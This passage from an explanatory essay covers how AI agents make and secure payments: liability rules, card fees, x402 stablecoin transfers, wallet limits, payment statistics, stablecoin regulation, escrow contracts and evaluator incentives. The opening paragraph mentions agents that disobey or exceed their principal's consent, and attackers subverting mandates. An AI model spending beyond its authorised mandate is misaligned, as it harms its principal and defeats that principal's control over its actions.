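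Opinions differ on who should bear the loss when an agent disobeys. A New York enforcement attorney on the panel that PYMNTS covered would put it on the AI provider. Kamdar would divide responsibility according to the mandate. The customer might bear the loss if they left out proper safeguards, and the regulated company responsible for the agent might bear it if the agent went beyond the customer's clear consent. A nominee for a senior Treasury post declined to take a position on the question at a Senate hearing, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. Kamdar's division gives each side a reason to take care, but it works only if someone can tell whether the mandate was clear. Attackers can also subvert such mandates, so a payment may pass every check even though the principal didn't want it.

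### Money and the five questions

Money does well on proportionality as long as the payment is small relative to each principal's wealth, but fees reduce what the recipient gets. A common American fee for accepting a card online is 2.9 percent plus 30 cents, so A would receive about $679 of B's $700. The lowest price A could accept rises from $500 to about $515, which hardly matters when the swap is worth $400. On a payment of five cents, the fixed part of the fee alone is six times the payment. Money is divisible to the cent, but card fees make payments that small impractical. Making them practical is one aim of stablecoin payment protocols such as x402.

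Delivery is more complicated, because a card payment becomes irreversible, or reaches finality, long after the bank approves it. Customers can often dispute a charge for about 120 days, so B could unload its fruit in the morning and contest the $700 the following month. Mekkaoui explains in *Chargebacks* that the card issuer tends to refund the customer first and leave the merchant to argue afterwards. In the United States, a merchant can overturn a claim of fraud by showing earlier undisputed purchases from the same device or internet address, but a firm that has sold one crane slot to a stranger has no such history. In Europe, strong customer authentication shifts liability for fraud to the card issuer, but the merchant still faces disputes from genuine customers who regret the purchase or lie about it.

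Reversal also protects the payer, since B could dispute the charge if A took the money and kept the slot. Compared with a payment that can't be reversed, a card therefore favours the payer over the recipient. AP2's signed receipts should make false claims harder to sustain, but AP2 leaves the rules for deciding disputes to others.

Instant bank transfers, such as Brazil's Pix, India's UPI and FedNow in the United States, become final within seconds. They are "push" payments, in which the payer sends the money, while a card payment is a "pull", in which the recipient's side collects it. The initial version of AP2 supports pull payments by card, with push payments planned for later, and OpenAI's specification accepts only cards. So the protocols that give the principal the best record of its instructions started with the payments that are easiest to reverse.

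Payments between countries are slower. They often pass through several banks, each with its own opening hours and checks for crime, and the recipient may wait a day or more. Converting the currency costs extra, and A may not know exactly how much will arrive.

A payment promised for later can lose value before it arrives. If B agrees to pay A $700 in five years and prices rise by 3 percent a year, the payment will buy only what $604 buys today. If A's costs are in euros, a 10 percent fall in the dollar against the euro reduces what the payment buys by another tenth. For a side payment spread over many years, the choice of currency can therefore matter as much as the bargaining over the amount. The firms can link the sum to a price index or fix it in A's currency, but this moves the risk to B. Neither arrangement protects A if B goes bankrupt.

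Making a payment depend on a condition requires an extra arrangement. A merchant can have the bank reserve money on a card and collect it only after doing what was agreed, but the hold usually lasts only days and the merchant decides when to collect. An escrow agent or a bank guarantee can work better.

### Payments between rivals

Selling a crane slot is an ordinary contract. If A and B instead competed to carry fruit and B paid A to leave the business, the protocols would handle the payment just as easily, but the agreement would probably be a crime in the United States, where rivals may not divide a market between them. Both firms might gain, because the sum they are maximising leaves out the fruit growers, who would pay more for shipping. Side payments make such agreements easier to reach.

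The best-known cases involve drug patents. A company that wants to sell a generic version of a drug may claim that the patent on the original is invalid. Suppose the original maker earns $500 million a year without competition, and the two companies would earn a combined $200 million a year if they competed. Each year they delay competing gives them an extra $300 million between them, mostly at the expense of patients and insurers. The maker can therefore pay its challenger more than the challenger would earn by competing and still make more than it would with competition.

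In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the US Supreme Court considered such a bargain over AndroGel, a testosterone gel made by Solvay. Actavis had challenged Solvay's patent, and in 2006 it agreed to keep its generic off the market until 2015, 65 months before the patent expired. Solvay agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. The companies said the payments were for promoting AndroGel to doctors. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, argued that those services had little value and that the payments were for delaying the generic.

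A lower court had dismissed the case because the delay did not go beyond the life of the patent. The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal by five votes to three. It declined to presume that such payments are illegal and told courts to weigh each one's effects on competition, considering its size, the legal costs the settlement saves and the value of any services the recipient provides. A large payment that those savings and services don't explain suggests that the patent holder doubted its patent would survive. The companies could still settle without a payment by agreeing on an earlier date for the generic.

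Drug companies then argued that the ruling covered only cash. In *King Drug v. SmithKline Beecham* (2015), a federal appeals court considered GlaxoSmithKline's promise to the generic maker Teva not to sell its own unbranded version of Lamictal, an epilepsy drug. The first generic challenger can receive 180 days without competition from other generics, but the original maker may still sell an unbranded version during that time. The court held that the promise could break the law just as a cash payment could, since it could be worth millions to Teva and leave buyers paying higher prices. Another appeals court agreed in the *Loestrin* case (2016) that non-cash payments could break the law.

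Making the payment conditional does not avoid these rules either. In *Impax v. FTC* (2021), the drug maker Endo had promised its challenger Impax that it would not launch a competing generic of the painkiller Opana ER for 180 days, and that it would pay Impax a cash credit if sales of the drug collapsed before Impax could enter the market. Sales did collapse, and Endo paid $102 million. A third appeals court upheld the Commission's finding against Impax. Agents for rival firms could not avoid the rules by paying in computing time or favourable contract terms.

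### How cartels hide compensation

Members of a cartel agree on a high price and on each firm's share of sales, but in any year some will sell more than their share and others less, so they need side payments. Joseph Harrington and Andrzej Skrzypacz, in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (2011), modelled how members can compensate one another when none can see the others' prices and quantities. Their model matches practices in the cartels for citric acid, vitamins and lysine, an additive in animal feed.

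In the model, firms report their sales and then make payments that depend on the reports. A firm that secretly cuts its price attracts customers but has to pay its rivals for the extra sales, so it gains little by cheating. It could under-report its sales to reduce the payment, so Harrington and Skrzypacz make the cartel more likely to collapse when total reported sales are low. The added risk of collapse cancels what a firm would save by lying. The side payments are linear, meaning a fixed number of dollars for each unit sold, and quasilinear utility makes them easy to analyse.

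Cartel members have often made these payments by buying goods from one another. Suppose lysine sells for $2,000 a tonne and costs every producer $1,200 a tonne to make. A firm that has sold 1,000 tonnes too much buys 1,000 tonnes from a firm that has sold too little. It pays $2 million for goods it could have made for $1.2 million, which transfers $800,000 to the seller, though an auditor sees an ordinary invoice for $2 million.

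A bank transfer of $800,000 would be simpler. It would avoid the cost of shipping goods to a firm that makes them itself, and would work even if the two firms had different production costs. But it would leave a record of one competitor paying another for nothing in return. Parties with something to hide will therefore accept a less efficient form of payment if it looks like normal business. AP2's signed mandates and receipts, which honest firms want in case of a dispute, would be evidence against a cartel.

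Auditors of payments between agents have to look beyond transfers of money. Useful signs include a firm buying what it already makes, or rivals trading on terms they offer nobody else. These signs could also reveal a problem that no person intended, if agents told only to increase profit began making such trades on their own.

Bribery and sanctions laws also apply whatever the medium of payment. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act forbids giving a foreign official "anything of value" to win business, and in 2016 JPMorgan paid about $264 million to settle claims that it had hired relatives and friends of Chinese officials for that purpose. US sanctions generally forbid supplying funds, goods or services to listed people and organisations, and a firm can face civil penalties even if it did not know whom it was paying. Visa, Mastercard and Ant International began work in September 2026 on a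 shared way to recognise trusted agents, according to The Straits Times' *Payment firms Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up*, but to comply with sanctions a firm also has to know the principal behind the agent.

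## Stablecoins and other cryptocurrencies

Card fees make very small payments impractical, and customers can dispute a charge for months. Sellers can avoid both problems by taking payment on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together and anyone can read. The prices of some blockchain assets, such as bitcoin and ether, rise and fall with demand. A stablecoin is a token that its issuer tries to hold at a fixed value, usually one dollar, by keeping a dollar in reserve for each token and paying it out on request. Agents mostly use USDC, a stablecoin from the American company Circle.

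### The steps of an x402 payment

The most widely used protocol for these payments is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in May 2025. It is named after HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's engineers reserved for online payments in 1997 but hardly any website went on to use. According to API Evangelist, a foundation with about forty member organisations began operating in July 2026 to look after the protocol.

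Coinbase designed x402 for sellers of data and software services. To use it for the crane slot, firm A would treat the booking as something its server sells.

1. B's agent asks A's server for the morning slot.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms, which are the amount (700 USDC), the blockchain to use and A's address on it.
3. B's agent checks the terms against the deal it made. Its wallet then signs an authorisation to move exactly 700 USDC to A's address, with an expiry time and a one-off number that stops anyone from using it twice. The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached. No money has moved yet.
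4. A's server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and usually pays the network fee. The facilitator doesn't hold the money, as Cloudflare explains in its documentation. It also can't redirect the payment, because changing the amount or the address would invalidate the signature.
5. When the blockchain has recorded the transfer, the server sends the booking and a receipt.

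B needs no account with A and no contract, and the exchange takes two requests and two replies. Some sellers deliver before the money moves. *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments* (The Block, 2026) describes a Mastercard pilot in which a marketing agency's agent made nine payments for social media research and campaign images. The sellers checked each signed voucher before delivering and could redeem the vouchers later in batches. Batching saves fees, but the wallet may be empty by the time the seller redeems the vouchers, unless something reserves the money.

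### Keys and limits

The computers that run a blockchain accept any transfer that has a valid signature and enough money in the wallet to cover it. Whoever holds the wallet's private key, a long secret number, can produce that signature. If B's agent holds the key to a wallet with $50,000 in it, the agent can spend all $50,000, even if B's manager intended a lower limit. The facilitator does not check the manager's limit either.

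B therefore has to put the limit somewhere the agent can't change it. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang et al., 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, describes several places for it. B could keep the money in a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that refuses any payment outside its rules, such as a maximum per day. B could keep the money in its own account and give the agent's address an allowance to draw on. Or a wallet company could hold the key and sign only payments that B's rules permit. The simplest method is to give the agent a wallet with only $900 in it.

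That last method reveals B's limit to A, while AP2's separate mandates would hide it. Anyone can look up a wallet's balance on a public blockchain, and A's agent could often read an allowance or a contract's rules in the same way. B can hide its limit by having a wallet company enforce it privately, or by moving money into the wallet only after the agents have agreed on a price.

As with a card mandate, a limit can't stop a bad payment that falls within it. Zhang and colleagues list misuse of this kind, under valid authorisation, among the field's main open problems.

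### How much agents pay this way

Because the ledger is public, outsiders can count the payments. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures x402 on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started, and less precisely on another blockchain, Solana. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), written for the analytics company TRM Labs, counts payments on three blockchains. *AI Agents Are Starting to Pay for Things in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports Coinbase's own total. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives a count by the data company Artemis, which removed payments it identified as tests or as traders paying themselves. The averages in the table are the totals divided by the number of payments.

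| Count | Coverage | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Ling and colleagues | Solana, same period | 49.5 million | $9.0 million | 18 cents |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Coinbase | To late April 2026 | 165 million | About $50 million | 30 cents |
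| Artemis, for Visa | To 21 April 2026, filtered | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |

Visa and Daodu both describe the average payment as a fraction of a cent, which their own totals contradict. The average is not typical, however. The analytics company Chainalysis found that more than 87 percent of payments on Base were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents, according to wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*. But payments above $1 made up about 95 percent of the value by early 2026, according to another Chainalysis study reported in crypto.news' *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*.

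Nearly all payments by agents are in USDC. Circle, which issues USDC, puts the token's share at 98.8 percent, and its chief executive gave a figure of 99.3 percent for x402 in the second quarter of 2026. Circle has an interest in reporting a high share, but Hodge found 99.6 percent using a test that covered any asset.

The main claim that agents pay with a floating coin comes from the founder of t54.ai, a payments start-up. He says agents have made more than 10 million payments on the XRP Ledger, in the floating coin XRP or the dollar stablecoin RLUSD, according to COINTURK's *XRPL üzerinde AI ajan ödemeleri 10 milyon işlemi aştı*. His figure should be treated with caution, because Ling and colleagues found that a group of wallets linked to t54 made 29.5 million payments on Base, of which less than 1 percent reached anyone outside the group.

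### How much of it is trade

A seller can very cheaply inflate the number of payments it receives. Ling and colleagues estimate that all 136.7 million payments on Base cost about $356,000 in network fees, or a quarter of a cent each, and the facilitators paid those fees. Public indexes rank services by their number of payments, so a service has a reason to pay itself.

Ling and colleagues tested for this by tracing where each payer's money came from and where the recipient sent it afterwards. In 21 percent of the payments, which made up 54 percent of the value, a wallet paid itself or the money stayed within a closed group of wallets. Three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025 and all stopped within two seconds of each other. Another 64 percent of the payments, which made up 17 percent of the value, passed between linked wallets in groups that were not completely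 closed. In the largest such group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to one address, which returned 98 percent of the money to the wallets' original funder.

That leaves 15 percent of the payments. Ling and colleagues estimate the value of independent trade at between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only payments to services in Coinbase's public catalogue from payers with no known link to those services, so it leaves out private services. The upper figure includes everything they could not prove fictitious. The range is wide because, on the ledger, a company that manages wallets for thousands of real customers may look much like one owner circulating money among their own wallets.

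Ordinary scripts can also use x402, so trade on it may not be trade by agents. Hodge first removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He then looked for wallets that made small payments of varying size. Depending on how strict the test was, between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of the remaining value, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of agents. An agent that always pays one service the same price would fail his test, so the true figure may be higher.

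Press reports can be much less accurate. Bloomberg reported $24 million in payments by agents for the 30 days to 7 March 2026. Noah Levine of the venture capital firm a16z replied that the ledger showed about $3 million, or $1.6 million after Artemis's filter, according to Bloomingbit's *a16z*. Artemis is also more hopeful about the trend, estimating that the artificial share of activity has fallen from around 90 percent to the 20 percent range, according to the research company Four Pillars. Ling and colleagues found fewer payments after the largest self-payment campaigns ended, but a small set of payers still made almost all payments in the spring of 2026.

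### Purchases are not side payments

The real trade consists mainly of small purchases. Firecrawl, for example, sells web scraping for one cent a query, according to a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*. The seller posts a price, and the agent pays it or goes elsewhere. A side payment is usually much larger than a cent, and the two sides have to bargain over the amount.

Nothing in x402 prevents such a payment, because A's server can quote $700 to B alone. The same kind of signed authorisation already carries larger sums outside x402. It moved $772 million on Base during the period that Ling and colleagues studied, 89 percent of it in transfers above $1,000. But the ledger records amounts and addresses, not the reasons for payments, so none of these studies could identify side payments. The figures are good evidence that software can deliver dollars by this method, but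 not that agents have used it to compensate one another for agreeing to a deal.

### Price swings between promise and payment

For a principal who earns and spends in dollars, a stablecoin that keeps its value works like money, and the earlier analysis of wealth applies unchanged. A coin with a floating price adds risk. Suppose a coin costs $100 today and B promises A seven coins for a slot next month. A needs at least $500 to give up the slot, which is worth $900 to B. If the coin falls to $60 before B pays, A receives $420 and would have done better to keep the slot. If it rises to $140, B pays $980 for a benefit of $900.

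If the two prices are equally likely, the seven coins are worth $700 on average, and two firms that care only about averages might agree to the swap. But at either price one of them will want to back out, because the swap is worthwhile for both only while the coin stays between about $71 and $129.

The next table shows how the risk grows with time. It assumes an annual volatility of 50 percent, roughly bitcoin's in recent years, and price changes that follow a bell curve. The middle column gives one standard deviation, and the price moves by less than that about two times in three.

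| Time from promise to payment | Usual swing in a $700 payment | Chance that one firm would want to back out |
|---|---|---|
| One day | $18 | Almost none |
| 30 days | $100 | 5% |
| 90 days | $174 | 25% |
| One year | $350 | 57% |

A principal whose wealth is small compared with the payment also loses because a risky sum is worth less to such a person than its average. The householder in the earlier example, who had $100,000, would accept no less than $64,872 to give up quiet nights. If the haulage company pays in a coin that is equally likely to gain or lose half its value before it arrives, the householder would need coins worth about $68,380 at signing. A company that gained $66,000 from working at night could therefore reach a deal in dollars but not in the coin.

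The firms can reduce the risk from price swings by setting the price in dollars and converting it to coins when the payment is due. If A sells the coins within ten minutes, their value usually changes by about $1.50. B also has to buy the coins at the time of payment, or it bears the risk while its agent holds them. With these precautions, the coin is little more than a way of moving dollars, and a stablecoin does that in fewer steps.

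A firm with costs in euros bears the same currency risk when paid in USDC as when paid in dollars. A company that owes debts in ether can avoid currency risk on those debts by being paid in ether.

### When USDC lost its peg

Stablecoins can also lose value, though the best-known case was brief. Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023, and Circle disclosed that $3.3 billion of USDC's reserves, about 8 percent of the total, was in the bank. Losing all of it would have left about 92 cents behind each token. Banks were closed for the weekend, so holders could not redeem their tokens for dollars through Circle, and many sold them to other buyers. The price fell to about 87 cents on Saturday. On Sunday the US authorities guaranteed all the bank's deposits, and by Monday USDC was close to a dollar again.

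A $700 payment that arrived that Saturday would have fetched about $609 if A had sold at once, which still covered A's $500 cost. If the firms had agreed on $550, A would have received about $479 and lost money on the swap. Either way, a recipient who didn't need dollars until Monday lost almost nothing.

### Finality, freezes and lost keys

Base adds a block of payments every two seconds, and within roughly half an hour a payment is about as hard to reverse as one on Ethereum, the larger blockchain on which Base depends. After that nobody can take the payment back, which favours the recipient, whereas a card's dispute period favours the payer. Visa concedes that there is no settled way to reverse a payment that went wrong once agents are paying one another thousands of times an hour. If A took the $700 and kept the slot, B would have to sue, which requires knowing who A is. The firms could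 avoid the problem with an escrow contract that holds the money until the swap has happened.

Finality also means that no bank can recall a transfer if B's agent copies the wrong address. If A loses the only copy of its key, the $700 stays at A's address permanently, and anyone who steals the key can empty the wallet. Firms can reduce these risks by splitting a key among several people or paying a company to keep it, but that company can be hacked or go bankrupt.

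A stablecoin's issuer may be able to freeze tokens even after a payment is final on the blockchain. Circle, the American company that issues USDC, can add any address to a list in the coin's contract, after which the tokens there can't move. It froze about $75,000 this way in August 2022, when the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that disguises where coins came from. This power can help a victim of fraud if the issuer acts before the thief sells the tokens. It also means that whether a recipient can use the money depends on the issuer and on any court or government that can give it orders. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it, so a firm or state that expects to face American sanctions may prefer it to USDC despite its unstable price.

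Compliance checks can stop a stablecoin payment before any money moves. *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails* (See and Tan, 2026) presents a demonstration in which a smart contract checks each transfer against rules on sanctions and the source of the funds, then passes it, fails it or marks it as pending. When a payment exceeded the limit for funds of unexplained origin, an agent proposed splitting it. The part within the limit went through at once, and the contract held the rest until the buyer proved where the money came from.

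Splitting a payment this way works better for a shop than for agents striking a bargain. If the limit were $400, A would receive $400 now and $300 later, or perhaps never. Giving up the slot costs A $500, so A should refuse to move until the second part arrives, and the fruit may have spoiled by then. Agents that bargain over large sums would be better off running the checks before they agree on a date.

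Many checks depend on knowing who is paying, which a wallet address doesn't reveal. Investing News Network's *Proof and Circle Show How AI Agents Can Prove Who They Act* describes a demonstration, announced by Circle and the identity company Proof, in which a seller's server asks an agent for both payment and proof of who sent the agent. The agent returns a verified credential and the person's signed approval of that purchase, without disclosing the rest of the identity document. This would help A show that it had not knowingly dealt with a sanctioned firm, and would give A evidence of B's consent.

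### The rules in the United States and the European Union

The two main stablecoin laws have no special rules for AI agents, but they affect agents' payments by regulating the companies that issue the tokens and hold the keys. The American law, the GENIUS Act, was enacted in July 2025 and takes effect by 18 January 2027. It requires an approved issuer to hold at least a dollar of safe assets, such as cash and short-term government debt, for every dollar of tokens. If the issuer fails, holders have first claim on those reserves. From July 2028, exchanges and wallet companies generally may not offer Americans a stablecoin from an unapproved issuer, which will limit the tokens that an American firm's agent can easily use.

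The Act also requires issuers to be able to freeze or destroy tokens under a lawful order. Every approved issuer must therefore have the power that Circle used in 2022, so agents can't avoid it by switching to another approved stablecoin.

The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, or MiCA, has applied to stablecoins since June 2024. Anyone who issues a token tied to a single currency must be licensed as a bank or electronic money institution and redeem the token at face value whenever a holder asks. Circle has a French licence that covers USDC. A company that holds customers' keys in the EU also needs authorisation, but a firm that holds only its own keys does not.

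These rules make a fall like the one in 2023 less likely but still possible. The GENIUS Act lets issuers keep part of their reserves in bank deposits, and MiCA requires them to keep at least 30 percent there. Both laws also forbid issuers from paying interest to holders. If a safe deposit earns 4 percent, a principal who leaves $700 in an agent's wallet for a year gives up $28 in interest, so stablecoins are better for making a payment than for holding money for one due much later.

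Under MiCA, the issuer of a foreign-currency stablecoin must stop creating new tokens when people use the stablecoin for payments in the euro area more than 1 million times a day and for more than €200 million a day. Ling and colleagues' figures come to about 490,000 payments a day on Base worldwide, about half the threshold for the number of payments, but worth only about $158,000. Agents' payments alone would have to grow more than a thousandfold in value to trigger the limit. Agents settling large deals in USDC would bring it closer much faster than agents buying web pages for a cent.

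## Escrow: making payment depend on performance

Card payments favour the payer, who can dispute them, while blockchain payments favour the recipient, who can keep them. A deal between strangers needs something that protects both sides. Suppose firm A's barge is blocking a berth that firm B needs in the morning, and B offers A $100 to move it overnight. Moving it would cost A $60 in fuel and wages and would be worth $140 to B. If B pays first, A can keep the $100 without moving the barge. If A moves the barge first, B no longer has a reason to pay. If the firms' agents never expect to deal with each other again, both may refuse to go first, and each firm then misses out on a $40 gain.

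### Paying in instalments

When a job divides into parts, the parties can risk a little at a time. Suppose B wants A's crew to clean 100 containers at $1 each. Cleaning each one costs A 60 cents and is worth $1.40 to B. A cleans a batch, B pays for it, and A cleans the next.

Once A has cleaned the last batch, B has nothing more to gain from A and no reason to pay. A can foresee this and will not clean the last batch. The same reasoning then applies to the batch before it, and so on back to the first.

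Instalments can still work if walking away costs B something. Otherwise, no division into batches is safe. Suppose B would lose $5 of future business by cheating. It will then pay a final instalment of up to $5, and will pay more earlier on because it also stands to lose 40 cents on every container A has yet to clean. Working backwards, A can safely clean batches of 23, 25, 18, 13, 9, 7 and 5 containers.

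Sandholm and Lesser (1995), in *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems*, studied exchanges of this kind, in which each side must always gain more from continuing than from disappearing with what it has. Sandholm's *eMediator* later described an online service with a planner that divides an exchange into chunks and puts them in a safe order. Sandholm and Wang (2002), in *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design*, compared exchanges with and without a third party. They found that whether safe exchange is possible depends on the kinds of item involved and on the costs of transferring items, cheating and using an escrow service.

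These conditions are hard for AI agents to meet. Because operators can replace their agents at will, the safe final instalment may be close to zero. Many side payments are also for something indivisible, such as moving a barge or providing a crane slot.

### Why strict fairness needs a third party

*Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, defines a fair protocol by what it guarantees to an honest party, meaning one that follows the rules. If both parties are honest and want the exchange, each gets the other's item. The protocol always ends for an honest party, who never loses anything of value because the other cheated. Pagnia and Gärtner had proved in 1999 that two parties cannot achieve all of this by themselves when messages may take any length of time. One party has to send the last message that matters, and the other cannot tell whether that message is slow or will never come.

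Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange is impossible without some participant that everyone trusts in advance, even when messages arrive within known times.

The trusted party doesn't have to handle every deal. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed an "optimistic" protocol for exchanging digital signatures, in which the trusted party acts only when a player cheats or crashes. This works best if the trusted party can supply the missing item itself. A port operator could supply the crane slots by changing the bookings, but it couldn't easily supply the barge. It would have to compensate B with money instead, which Pagnia and colleagues rank as a weaker form of fairness.

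### Escrow by smart contract

In an escrow, a third party holds the payment until the recipient has performed. A smart contract can hold it, usually in a stablecoin. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard contract of this kind for agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. The draft calls the payer the client and the recipient the provider, and adds an evaluator who decides whether the provider has done the job. With B as client and A as provider, the job is always in one of six states.

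| State | What has happened | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Open | B's agent has named A, an evaluator and a deadline, and the firms can set the price | B funds the job or cancels it |
| Funded | The contract holds B's $100 | A submits its work, the evaluator refuses, or the deadline passes |
| Submitted | A has reported that the barge has moved and recorded a hash of its evidence | The evaluator accepts or refuses, or the deadline passes |
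| Completed | The evaluator has accepted, and the contract has paid A, less any fees | Nothing |
| Rejected | B has cancelled or the evaluator has refused, and the contract has returned any money to B | Nothing |
| Expired | The deadline passed without a ruling, and someone has triggered B's refund | Nothing |

Once B funds the job, it cannot withdraw the money by itself before the deadline, so A can start work knowing that the $100 is there. But A still depends on the evaluator to get paid. The draft lets B be its own evaluator, and B could then refuse the work after the barge had moved. If an independent evaluator does nothing, the money also goes back to B at the deadline. A's agent should insist on an evaluator that B doesn't control and on a deadline well after the work is due.

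B can also attach a hook, a second contract that runs before and after most steps. A faulty or malicious hook could block the evaluator's acceptance until the deadline, when B gets its refund. Crapis and colleagues deliberately exempted refunds from hooks, which protects the client but not the provider. Their sample code accepts only hooks that an administrator has approved.

The draft requires the client to state the price it expects when it funds the job, so that the provider cannot raise it at the last moment. The sample code omits this check, so if B allowed the contract to draw up to $900, A could raise the price from $100 to $900 just before B's payment went through. The sample code also lets an administrator replace the contract's program, so both firms have to trust the administrator with the money.

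Few agents have used the standard so far. *Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its deployment in early 2026 as limited. A participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread later welcomed what they believed to be the standard's first use in production.

### Matching the deadlines

A single deadline causes problems when the recipient's own system also has a time limit. For example, A's booking system might hold a crane slot for B until noon. If the escrow contract returned B's money at 11:50 and the booking system confirmed the slot at 11:55, A would have given up the slot without being paid.

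In *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026) propose rules to prevent this. All three work for XDC AI, which would operate the protocol, and they have not yet measured a working version. A buyer's agent first gets a temporary hold on the goods and a signed offer, then places the money in escrow. The operator releases the money to the seller when the seller's system reports that it has delivered. If delivery fails, the operator cancels the payment. If the operator does nothing, the buyer can reclaim the money after a deadline.

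The protocol sets three times, which must satisfy

t₁ + M < t₂ ≤ t₃ − δ

Here t₁ is the last moment at which the seller's system may confirm the sale, t₂ is when the buyer can reclaim the money, and t₃ is when the seller's temporary hold runs out. M is the time allowed for the operator and the blockchain to complete the payment, and δ is the allowance for differences between clocks. Mohammadkhani and colleagues put M at under five minutes and δ at 30 seconds. If A's hold ends at noon, B could reclaim its money from 11:59, and A's system would have to confirm by 11:54. If the payment still arrives too late, the operator bears the loss.

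The evidence needed to release the money depends on what the buyer bought. The contract can check events on the blockchain itself. For shipped goods and confirmed appointments, the operator's software signs a record of what the seller's system reported, and the buyer has a short time, such as 24 hours, to challenge it. For services on site, such as moving a barge, the seller's own statement releases the money, with perhaps 72 hours for a challenge. When the quality of the work is a matter of opinion, the money stays in escrow until the buyer or an arbiter accepts the work. Mohammadkhani and colleagues point out that a signed record proves only what someone reported, not, for example, that an airline issued a ticket.

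### Swaps that need no evaluator

If both items being exchanged are on blockchains, the contracts can check them without help. If they are on the same blockchain, one transaction can move both, and the blockchain carries out all of it or none of it. If they are on different blockchains, the parties can use an atomic swap. Suppose A wants to exchange some bitcoin for 700 USDC that B holds on Base.

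1. A's agent picks a secret number and computes its hash. It locks the bitcoin so that B can take it by presenting the secret within 48 hours. After that the bitcoin goes back to A.
2. B's agent, which can see the hash but not the secret, locks the 700 USDC under the same hash for 24 hours.
3. A's agent takes the USDC by presenting the secret, which makes the secret public.
4. B's agent reads the secret and takes the bitcoin.

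If A never presents the secret, both parties get their own assets back. B's lock must expire first, because if both expired at the same moment, A could take the USDC in the last minute and leave B no time to collect the bitcoin. Each blockchain only has to check a hash and the time.

The swap slightly favors A. Once B has locked its USDC, A can wait almost a day to see how the price of bitcoin moves before deciding whether to complete the exchange. At the 50 percent annual volatility assumed earlier, that option is worth about $7 on a $700 swap, and B gets nothing for it unless B's agent asks for a better price.

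The crane slot could change hands this way if the port issued bookings as tokens and honoured them for whoever held them. But no blockchain records where A's barge is. A contract can get that information only from an oracle, a person or program that reports outside events to it, such as the evaluator in ERC-8183. Xu (2026) writes in *The Agent Economy* that a smart contract can be the agreement, the escrow agent and the court at once. Xu's example is a computation whose provider submits a cryptographic proof that it finished the work. No such proof exists for a barge's location, so the contract can be no more reliable than the oracle.

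### When the evaluator makes mistakes

Suppose the evaluator judges the barge's position from a harbour camera. In fog it may fail to see that the berth is clear and refuse payment for good work. Let q be the probability of this mistake. It accepts a false report from A with probability r. A can do the work, which costs $60, or leave the barge where it is and claim to have moved it.

A's average profit from doing the work is 100(1 − q) − 60. Its average profit from shirking is 100r, because shirking costs nothing and sometimes gets paid. Doing the work therefore pays at least as well if

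100(1 − q − r) ≥ 60

For A to earn at least as much by working as by shirking, the two error rates must add up to no more than 0.4. If both are 0.1, A makes $30 on average by working and $10 by shirking. If the rate of accepting false claims rises to 0.35, shirking makes $35 on average and A does better by cheating, even though the evaluator still catches most false claims.

Wrong refusals weaken A's reason to be honest just as much as wrong acceptances do. If an evaluator becomes stricter, so that r falls by 0.05 while q rises by 0.1, cheating becomes relatively more attractive.

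A seller's deposit gives A more to lose. Suppose that A places D dollars in escrow as well, gets them back if the evaluator accepts the work, and forfeits them if it refuses. The average profit from working becomes 100(1 − q) − qD − 60, the average profit from shirking becomes 100r − (1 − r)D, and working pays at least as well if

(100 + D)(1 − q − r) ≥ 60

A deposit of $100 raises the highest acceptable total error from 0.4 to 0.7. But A will turn the job down if honest work loses money on average. With this deposit, honest work earns 40 − 200q, so A declines if q exceeds 0.2.

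| Deposit | Working beats shirking if q + r is at most | Honest work is profitable if q is at most | Shirking is profitable if r is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| $50 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| $100 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| $300 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

Deposits suit an evaluator that is easy to fool but seldom refuses good work. If q is 0.1 and r is 0.4, A would cheat without a deposit and work honestly with one of $100. If q is 0.25 and r is 0.1, A would work honestly without a deposit but turn down the job if it had to deposit $100. B could get A to accept by raising the price to about $114, which B can afford because a clear berth is worth $140 to it.

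A deposit is also harder for a poor principal to provide. With a $100 deposit and $60 in costs, A needs $160 before it earns anything. If the forfeited deposit goes to B, a refusal is worth $200 to B, which gives B a strong reason to influence the evaluator. A contract that destroyed the forfeited deposit, or sent it to someone unconnected with the deal, would leave A's incentives unchanged and halve B's gain from a wrong refusal.

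Several evaluators can do better than one. If the error rates q and r are both 0.25, their sum is too high for honest work to pay at a $100 price with no deposit. If three evaluators decide by majority vote and their mistakes are independent, each error rate falls to about 0.16 and honest work pays again. But three programs looking at the same foggy picture will tend to make the same mistake, so the vote adds little.

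### Evaluators who cheat

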